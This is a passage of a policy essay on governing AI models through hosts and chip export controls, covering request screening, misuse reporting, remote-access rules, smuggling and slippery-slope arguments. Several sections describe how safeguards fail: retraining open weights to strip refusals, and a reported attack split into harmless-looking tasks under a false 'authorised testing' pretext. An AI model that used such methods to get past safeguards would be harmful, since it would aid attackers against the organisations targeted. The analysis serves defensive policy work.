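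Limits based on ownership are easier to apply because the customer is a company with registration papers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported regions. But the host has to trace owners through several layers of companies and check again when the owners change. A front company with a cooperative director can still get through.

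Limits based on nationality make more sense against a rival state than against misuse, because they let an American criminal use a model but block a Canadian hospital's security team.

A vetted-access programme, like the one Anthropic uses for Mythos 5, admits only customers whose work someone has examined. The host can then relax its filters for professional security testers. Vetting is practical for a few hundred organisations but not for millions of individual customers. The host also depends on each organisation to keep its own access secure.

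### Screening requests

Attackers can easily retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, but a host can use a classifier to screen requests to the model. Retraining doesn't affect the classifier, which is a separate program on the host's machines. Requiring hosts to screen requests could replace some of the protection lost when the developer published the weights, at least when people use the model through a host.

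Filtering need not take much computation. Anthropic's first published classifiers of this kind added about 24 percent to the computation needed for an answer, and a later version added about 1 percent. Small hosts could start with free classifiers from Meta or OpenAI, but they would still need people to decide what to block, test the filter and respond to new jailbreaks. Even Anthropic needed more than two weeks to install an improved filter after Amazon's warning.

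A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks and told the model they were doing authorised security testing. If they had also spread the tasks across several hosts, no single host would have seen the whole attack.

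Some hosts also run weights that the customer supplied or modified. These hosts can screen requests, but they may not know what the model can do, so they can't easily tell which requests are risky.

### Keeping records and reporting misuse

Records help a host find attacks that a filter that checks requests one at a time missed. In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, investigated for ten days, closed accounts and warned the organisations affected. The attackers had succeeded in a few cases, but Anthropic stopped the rest of the campaign on its own service. A company that had only sold the attackers chips could not have done this.

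With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a policy of retaining customer data. When staff learn of a new jailbreak, they can search stored requests to see who else has used it. But someone could also steal those requests or demand them in court, which is a particular problem for doctors and lawyers.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a less intrusive approach, in which software keeps and inspects a log only when a very precise filter finds signs of a particular kind of misuse. Precision matters because nearly all requests are harmless. If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then:

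share of flags that are real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the rest produces 95 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 500 is correct. For about half to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless request in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a law shouldn't make hosts report every flag. The government would receive thousands of innocent people's requests every day and learn very little from them.

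It would be better to require hosts to report confirmed serious misuse, much as SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents. The law would have to define serious misuse and specify who receives the reports. It should also protect a host that warns its competitors about an attacker's account, since the attacker will probably try them next.

Monitoring is much harder when the customer rents a bare machine. The same paper suggests that checking content there might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner can't read. A cloud company could instead look for unusual patterns of computation, since a search for software flaws might use far more computation than ordinary work. But it is unclear whether the company could tell such searches apart from the work of legitimate customers who also use a lot of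 computation.

### Refusing to host a named model

A government could also order hosts to stop offering a particular model. Each host could comply within minutes, but officials would have to reach every host and decide which modified versions the order covers.

A host can recognise an exact copy of a weights file by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Cursor's Composer 2 is built on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and Thomson Reuters uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". Whoever writes a rule against hosting Kimi or Qwen would have to decide whether it covers these products. Thomson Reuters runs its version on its own infrastructure, so a duty on outside hosts would not affect it.

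Such an order could also make matters worse. If American hosts dropped Qwen or Zhipu's GLM, customers could buy access directly from the Chinese developers. Those developers would then receive the customers' requests, which Airbnb's arrangement was meant to prevent. A company can block the network addresses of known AI services, such as those that *Detecting Shadow AI* lists, but it has to keep adding new addresses.

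The government has more control over what it pays for. The House chairmen want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from using the money to buy Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak. This would reduce demand for the models, but private hosts could still offer them. AsiaOne reported that, as of 20 November, US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

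### What does the law require of hosts now?

No American law in force appears to require companies that only host models to identify their users, screen requests or report misuse. None of the main federal bills of 2025 and 2026 appears to create a general duty of this kind either. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their duties on developers. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security power over remote use, which could include use of a hosted model, but it sets no standard for screening.

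The closest existing rule is the November regulation on remote access to chips. It sometimes requires a licence when remote access helps supply a model to companies from China and certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data-centre operators may need to know who their customers' customers are. The rule covers large foreign data centres and barely addresses American hosts with American users.

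The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models mainly on the companies that develop them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on those duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company that only hosts a published model, without modifying it, does not meet that threshold.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public, including through an interface for other software, to act against users who break the law with it, keep records and report to the authorities. This shows that a government can impose such duties on a large industry. But China's rules also cover banned political speech, and a monitoring system built to catch hackers could also be used to enforce those bans.

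### Small hosts and foreign hosts

Duties on hosts could push the market towards the largest clouds, which already have lawyers and security teams. The 2024 proposal partly addressed this by letting a small reseller adopt the identity-check programme of the company whose services it resold. Similarly, a cloud company or the government could supply small hosts with a tested classifier for screening.

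Exempting small hosts altogether would be a mistake if they run the same models as large ones, because attackers would choose an exempt host. Exempting less capable models makes more sense. A small company serving a translation model would then have no obligations, while one serving the strongest open model would have to screen requests.

Foreign hosts are harder to restrict. Commenters on an early version of the cloud proposal warned that customers would move to companies based abroad. The proposal also left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so some customers might have avoided it by moving to their current provider's foreign subsidiary.

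Ansari examined 20 methods of governing models in use and found that major companies already had working technology for 15 of them. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on four companies' documents, though a second person rated seven of the methods and agreed on five. The ratings also assume that the host cooperates, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a host with a state's resources, which might, for example, lie about which model it is running. American requirements would therefore work on companies that want to stay in business in the United States, but much less on a host that exists to serve people those companies have turned away.

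An attacker who gets banned can switch hosts more easily if the model is open-weight. Someone banned by Together AI can get exactly the same model elsewhere, while someone banned by OpenAI can get OpenAI's model from an unauthorised host only if the weights leak or the host resells someone else's access.

### How hard is it to run a leading open model alone?

A person who doesn't want to deal with any host needs the weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them:

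memory for the weights ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

A comment posted under *Fable in Shackles*, an investor's essay from June, said the leading Chinese models have roughly a trillion weights and fit on older eight-chip servers. The arithmetic supports this. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Developers often store each weight in half a byte, which reduces the total to 500 GB, usually with a small loss of quality.

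| Machine | Memory | Holds a trillion weights at one byte each? | At half a byte each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-end gaming card | 32 GB | No | No |
| Eight Nvidia H100 chips | 640 GB | No | Yes, with 140 GB to spare |
| Server with ordinary memory | 768 GB | No | Yes, but it runs slowly |
| Eight Nvidia H200 chips | 1,128 GB | Yes, with 128 GB to spare | Yes |

The machine needs the spare memory to hold the text it is processing. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, eight H100s cost $24 an hour, or about $8,000 for two weeks. That is within the $10,000 budget that the RAND report on weight security gives as typical for a lone professional attacker. Free software can load the weights and answer requests, and an experienced engineer could probably set it up in a day.

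Someone unwilling to rent chips could use a server with ordinary memory. Its speed depends largely on how fast it can read the weights needed for each token:

tokens per second ≤ GB read per second ÷ GB of weights used per token

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, or 16 GB at half a byte per weight, so a server that reads 460 GB per second could produce at most about 29 tokens per second, and in practice fewer. At 10 per second, it would produce 864,000 tokens a day. That is plenty for one person asking how to do something dangerous, but far too few to run hundreds of AI agents against many targets at once.

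A state or a criminal gang can do without hosts quite easily. People with little money or technical skill will find it harder, and duties on hosts would affect them most, though they could still run a smaller model themselves. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models fits on a single H100 GPU, and models of that size keep improving.

The 2024 identity proposal would be more useful here than for ordinary hosted models, because it covers people who rent servers. If hosts had to screen requests to the most capable open models and cloud companies had to identify customers who rent large machines, an attacker refused by a host could not rent eight chips anonymously from an American company. They would need a false identity, a stolen account, a foreign supplier or their own machine.

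The same commenter on *Fable in Shackles* expects that new hardware will let developers build much larger models, which will not run on today's eight-chip servers. If developers publish such models, fewer people will be able to run the best ones without a host, so duties on hosts will cover more of their use. But this would not restore control over the trillion-weight models that people have already downloaded.

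## Can chip controls do the work instead?

A criminal who avoids every hosting company still needs chips to run a model, and a state that trains its own frontier models needs tens of thousands of them. Chip controls can therefore affect criminals and states that a government can't reach through a developer or a host. The United States has used such controls against China since October 2022.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

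Anyone can copy a weights file, but only a few companies can make an advanced AI chip. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes chips that contain billions of transistors and depend on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is in short supply. A company that moves thousands of these chips leaves invoices, shipping records and a large electricity bill, so officials can at least roughly count them.

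TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the US can still control them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, including practically every leading AI chip.

The number of chips needed to train a model depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, that takes 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds):

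10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

A developer with a tenth as many chips would need about two and a half years, and the model would be out of date by then. Large-scale use takes many chips too. Eight H100s can run one copy of a leading open model, but a company with millions of users or a state that wants to run thousands of AI agents at once needs far more.

### The controls since October 2022

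The first rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and Nvidia sold it there legally.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It stopped testing chips by the speed of data exchange and adopted performance density, a chip's computing power divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through intermediaries. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* adds that the new rule restricted sales to the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's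 *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

Other rules were meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories that make chips designed by other companies. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example if BIS has approved the designer. Without these checks, a Chinese designer could order chips from TSMC through a front company.

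Also in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened chip controls by saying Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Officials then approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in about six months, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data cited by Reuters.

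Approval did not mean that all of those chips reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips.

The main rules in early December 2026 depended on who would receive the chips:

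| Recipient | What the rules required |
|---|---|
| Company in China buying H200-class chips | A licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Company in China buying Nvidia's newer chips | In practice, an embargo |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | A licence |
| Non-US company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, since November |
| US company in one of those five countries | No licence, but monthly reports from the supplier |
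| Company in the United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless the sale involves only preapproved companies |
| Data centre in a country such as Japan | A licence if it will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country |

The rule on subsidiaries dates from 2023, but exporters became unsure whether it still applied after BIS promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the agency confirmed that the rule still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

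### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers.

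In a January 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel said much of the Malaysian capacity was for Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

BIS discouraged some of this in May 2025, when it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). But a red flag only obliges the supplier to look into the sale, and many companies believed the rental itself was legal.

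BIS now claims that some of it was illegal all along. It reads the 2023 rule as having already required a licence if a Chinese company was the data centre's only or main remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS tries to punish anyone for breaking it, the claim will probably be challenged in court, because it is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing.

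### The remote-access rule

BIS (2026) described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual admission for a regulator.

The main provision, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works in four steps:

1. A supplier plans to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States.
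2. The supplier knows, or has good reason to believe, that the data centre will provide computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. That computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's speed), counting linked data centres together.
4. The supplier must then apply for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.

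The same duty applies to a data centre that already has the chips. Suppose a company in Tokyo buys 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later decides to rent them all to ByteDance. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the Tokyo company needs a licence even though the chips never move.

The requirement still applies when the customer is an intermediary, such as a start-up in Singapore that rents the Tokyo chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. Suppliers therefore have to ask about their customers' customers. According to WilmerHale, a supplier whose data-centre customer refuses to provide enough information must presume that the sale would break the rule.

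Data centres count as linked if they share resources and workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together and whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are more likely than most to pass the chips on. US companies are exempt from this provision but not from the provision on renting chips. Amazon could send chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it would need one to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

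The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. Some reports, including Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), wrongly said it would take effect in 90 days. The 90-day period is for data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. Their operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not say exactly which prohibition this licence would lift, so the operators don't know what they would be violating if they missed the deadline.

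The rule also appears to have a large gap. It applies to chips that go to a foreign country or change use there, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals, but the Senate has not passed it.

### Turning 12 million TPP into chips

BIS defined TPP in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

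TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The number of bits is the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bits gives about the same result for either. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

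The H200 has the same TPP. TechCrunch arrived at about 750 chips of either type, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's figure is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which fits the newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion operations per second:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

Both figures are right, but they apply to different chips. Suppose one operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 more in Malaysia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, they provide about 12.6 million together, so the operator needs a licence.

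A Chinese developer that rented just under 760 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. At that rate, a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would take about four months, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The threshold therefore blocks frontier training but still allows a developer willing to wait several months to train a good model.

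The developer could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked. But it could run a finished model at all ten, since each copy answers requests on its own.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. An exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, reduces the burden on ordinary business, but it doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

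### Smuggling

Smugglers get chips to China by ordering servers for a company in a third country and having them shipped on. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chips being smuggled there. Reuters reported his remark that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack, but the weight is little obstacle when smugglers don't have to carry the servers themselves.

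In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips. The charges alone don't prove that the scheme happened as prosecutors describe.

The evidence on Megaspeed is less certain. Investigators have spent more than two years looking into whether it diverted chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. In late November the US put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which largely blocks further shipments. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

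Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is far below the nearly 900,000 chips that officials approved for Chinese companies in six months. A government that wants to limit China's computing power should probably worry about the sales it licenses at least as much as about smuggling.

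Huang has changed his position. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people do smuggle computers containing Nvidia's chips. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for checking which chips are running and where. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The tool should help with careless customers, but a dishonest one might disconnect the chips or never install it.

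Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. Lawmakers may add it to the annual defence bill, which they expect to pass this month. Nvidia has opposed making such checks compulsory.

### How much computing power does China have?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, expects Chinese companies to have as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, reports this estimate and IFP's finding that about 23 percent of the supply is abroad. That would equal roughly 390,000 H100s, mostly in Southeast Asia.

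Before the new rule, IFP expected Chinese companies to add the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it through renting. Fist, who now works there, thinks the rule could cut this by about half, though the article leaves unclear whether he means all the growth or only the rented part. The difference matters:

| Scenario for the end of 2027 | H100 equivalents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
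| No new rule | 3.0 million | None |
| Half of the rented growth disappears | About 2.7 million | 11 percent |
| Half of all growth disappears | About 2.35 million | 22 percent |

Even on the stronger reading, Chinese companies would have more computing power at the end of 2027 than they do now. At a steady rate of growth, the rule would set them back by about six months.

These estimates depend partly on how many chips China makes itself, and sources disagree on the number. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports three months later said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about four fifths of the TPP of an H100, so 600,000 of them would be equivalent to about 480,000 H100s.

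That is a lot of chips for China but few compared with Nvidia's output. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), estimated that Huawei's output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Huawei has since moved up the launch of its next chip by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. That won't help much if Huawei can't get enough memory or factory capacity to make the chip in large numbers.

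### Have the controls held back Chinese models?

The best Chinese open models are still only about four to eight months behind the American frontier. Critics of the chip controls take this as evidence that the controls failed, but some of the developers had good American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first export rule. Others rented chips abroad or, if Anthropic's accusations are right, saved computation by distilling American models.

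Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites an ABC News report that several Chinese laboratories are now stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more. That report came within three weeks of the remote-access rule, so it can only describe the laboratories' plans.

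Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have done without the controls, so we can't tell from a lag of a few months whether the controls achieved a lot or very little. My guess differs from Nvidia's, but the rule on renting will provide a fairer test. If the rule works and the lag stays the same through 2027, Chinese developers must have found a way to manage with fewer American chips.

### Amodei's argument for chip limits

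Dario Amodei argued for strict chip limits in his July statement for Anthropic on open-weight models. He reasoned that China can't make enough chips of its own and that more computing power produces more capable models, so China can't build better models than the US without American chips. He called denying it chips and chipmaking equipment "the most efficient and direct way" to stop a rival state from getting ahead.

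He made weaker claims for chip limits as a defence against misuse. They help indirectly, by making it harder to train models that American law can't reach. If a chip shortage delays the next strong Chinese open model by some months, defenders have those extra months to fix their software.

The argument for chip controls is stronger against the rival state than against misuse, because a military contest depends on who is ahead. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability, but the US benefits from that progress too, so it should keep its lead if it has far more chips. Misuse depends on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Once a developer can train such a model on a few hundred chips, a shortage of chips will no longer prevent misuse.

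Amodei accepts that distillation weakens the limits and can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Anthropic also gains from his proposal, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with every other buyer for scarce chips.

### What critics say the controls cost

Huang and his allies argue that the restrictions give the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei, which can then spend the revenue on better chips. Trump has sided with them. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that, on the day BIS released the new rule, he said of less advanced chips that "selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing".

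Whether Huang is right depends on what limits Huawei. If Huawei is short of customers, American chip sales would slow it down by taking some of them. If it already sells every chip it can make, American sales would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's output. McGuire's figures and the reported shortages fit the second case better, at least for now. In the longer term the critics have a stronger point, because a guaranteed home market makes it easier for Huawei and its suppliers to invest.

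Other countries bear some of the burden. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install next door without one. BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, who can't use the easier route open to designers in Taiwan and many allied countries. When the Biden administration tried worldwide licensing, the chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that it covered mainstream products regardless of how customers used them. The current rules are narrower, but suppliers everywhere still have to investigate their customers.

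China's Foreign Ministry accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to VOA. It promised "necessary measures". China has an obvious interest in objecting, but its complaint about trade interference is harder to dismiss, since the US is telling a data centre in Japan which customers it may serve.

### Why chip controls can't answer a jailbreak

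The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in one evening. Chip controls could not have done that, because Anthropic already had the chips it needed to run the model. Refusing to sell the company more would have left Fable 5 online with the same faulty safeguard. Similarly, export controls limit new supplies to China, but chips already installed there can keep running for years.

Chip rules also don't depend on what a model can do. BIS considers a chip's speed, its destination and who owns the customer. The exemption for recommender systems does depend on use, but a licence officer can't tell from an order for 1,000 H100s whether the buyer's chatbot will refuse to write ransomware. Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which required no hardware changes.

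Chip controls also apply to far more computing power than misuse requires. Misusing Fable 5 through a jailbreak takes only an account and an ordinary laptop. A downloaded model with a trillion weights can run on eight H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 127,000, or roughly 1 percent of the new threshold. Even a Chinese company could rent more than 90 such servers from one foreign data centre without triggering the rule on renting, and a criminal gang in Toronto or Berlin could rent any number.

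## Does restricting one point lead to restricting the next?

An official who restricts one jailbroken model may have a good reason to leave the others alone, but her successors may restrict them anyway. People who warn that limits on Fable 5 will end in limits on every chip are predicting what will happen politically. Their prediction could be right even if there is a consistent reason to stop at Fable 5.

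The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses a broad definition. There is a slippery slope whenever decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. In symbols:

size of the slope = P(B if A happens) − P(B if A doesn't happen)

If officials would have made decision B anyway, decision A didn't lead to it, even if A came first. The fact that someone could draw a sensible line between A and B doesn't rule out A leading to B, because other voters, judges and legislators have to be willing to draw the line there.

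### How one decision makes another more likely

Adopting one policy can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a public in which 20 percent want no police cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want both. Three in ten of the people who want cameras think they cost too much. A vote on cameras with face recognition gets 60 × 0.7 = 42 percent and fails, but plain cameras get 80 × 0.7 = 56 percent and pass, with the help of people who oppose face recognition. Once the government has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, so it passes with 60 percent.

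Identity checks on AI customers could work the same way. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut off everyone, and American companies complained. If hosts had recorded every customer's nationality, officials could have cut off only foreigners with much less political opposition, and might be more willing to do it again.

A law that people ignore can also create demand for a harsher one. Volokh illustrates this with a marijuana ban, and his invented vote shares apply equally well to a ban on hosting a named open-weight model. The options are no ban, a ban with little enforcement, or a ban backed by identity checks on everyone who rents a server, and any change needs 55 percent of the vote.

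| Order of preference | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| No ban, weak ban, strict ban | 10% |
| No ban, strict ban, weak ban | 20% |
| Weak ban, no ban, strict ban | 20% |
| Weak ban, strict ban, no ban | 10% |
| Strict ban, no ban, weak ban | 10% |
| Strict ban, weak ban, no ban | 30% |

A strict ban proposed at the start would get only 50 percent support, while a weak ban gets 60 percent. Once the weak ban has passed, the strict ban also gets 60 percent without anyone changing their mind, because the 20 percent in the second row think the ban is unwise but that an ignored ban is worse.

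Unequal treatment can have a similar effect. Some people would accept a rule that covers every AI company, or no rule at all, but not a rule that covers only Anthropic. If they can't get the rule repealed, they may vote to extend it to the other companies.

Decisions can also change opinions, because busy people treat the law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the Supreme Court let police record the numbers a person dialled without a warrant. Volokh writes that when Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, both sides argued about whether it resembled recording dialled numbers, and few asked whether the Court had been right. A future debate about AI might similarly focus on whether a new model resembles Fable 5. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where a subject is complicated and people have no firm views on it. That probably describes export law better than AI in general.

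Small steps attract little attention. Most voters don't care about a ban on a rare type of rifle, and reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh change in a series. A new limit on a chip's performance density is at least as obscure. But in a version of his argument published by Reason, Volokh calls the progression from one restriction to the next "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one".

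Finally, A can change who has political power. In another of his examples, half the voters own guns, and 80 percent of owners and 25 percent of non-owners oppose a handgun ban. Total opposition is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 25 = 52.5 percent. If a costly training requirement reduces owners to 40 percent of voters, opposition falls to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25 = 47 percent, and the ban can pass.

With AI, restricting one point may make it harder to restrict the next. A company that leaves Fable 5 for an open-weight model would then be hurt by a ban on open-weight models, so the more users a restriction displaces, the more opponents the next one has. More than 270 organisations signed the July letter defending open weights, and many of them depend on such models.

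### When is a slippery slope argument sound?

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as a slippery slope argument (Stancu, 2026, *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between*). *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) gives one of the stricter definitions. Someone arguing against a first step has to describe a series of steps that ends in catastrophe, usually with something that pushes people along it. The series must also include a grey zone in which people lose the ability to stop without knowing exactly when. Walton's example is heroin, which a user can stop taking at first but not later.

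The argument about AI restrictions fails by that definition because governments can stop, as the Commerce Department did when it withdrew its June order. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) requires only that one step make the next more likely, not inevitable or even very likely. This is close to Volokh's definition and is the fairer test here, since few critics of the June order claim that chip limits must follow.

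Jefferson (2014), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, suggests several things to check:

- How likely is the predicted outcome in this particular society, and is anyone already pushing for it?
- Is the outcome actually bad?
- Does the critic really object to the first step?

Some people are pushing for further restrictions. Sanders and Casar want a ban on superintelligence, and two House chairmen want Chinese models out of federal systems. But people disagree about whether the later restrictions would be bad. Dario Amodei wants strict chip limits, so the prospect that a rule on models will lead to them gives him no reason to oppose the rule. Many who warned about the precedent in June also thought the order itself was wrong, and explaining why would be a better argument. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, thinks that even a good slippery slope argument can be replaced by another that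 makes the same point with less trouble.

Jefferson also describes an experiment by Adam Corner and colleagues in which participants used the number of animal species in an area to judge whether it deserved protected status. Many who had said no changed their minds when they learned that a similar area had received that status. Policy judgements are less clear-cut than counts of species, but the result suggests that people most readily extend a decision from one case to another when they see the two as alike. GPT-5.5 is more obviously like Fable 5 than a shipment of processors is, so it is more plausible that restricting one model would lead to restricting another than to restricting chips.

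One common version of the argument is invalid because a somewhat arbitrary line doesn't imply that there is no difference between a small model and a frontier one. A line at 10^25 training operations, for example, might work no better than one at 9 × 10^24. Jefferson compares this to a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, which might save no more lives than 28 or 32.

Long chains of restrictions are also less likely than they sound. If limits on hosted models led to limits on open weights, then on hosts, and then on chips, with a 50 percent chance at each step, the chance of reaching limits on chips by that route would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent.

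### Where did restricted users go?

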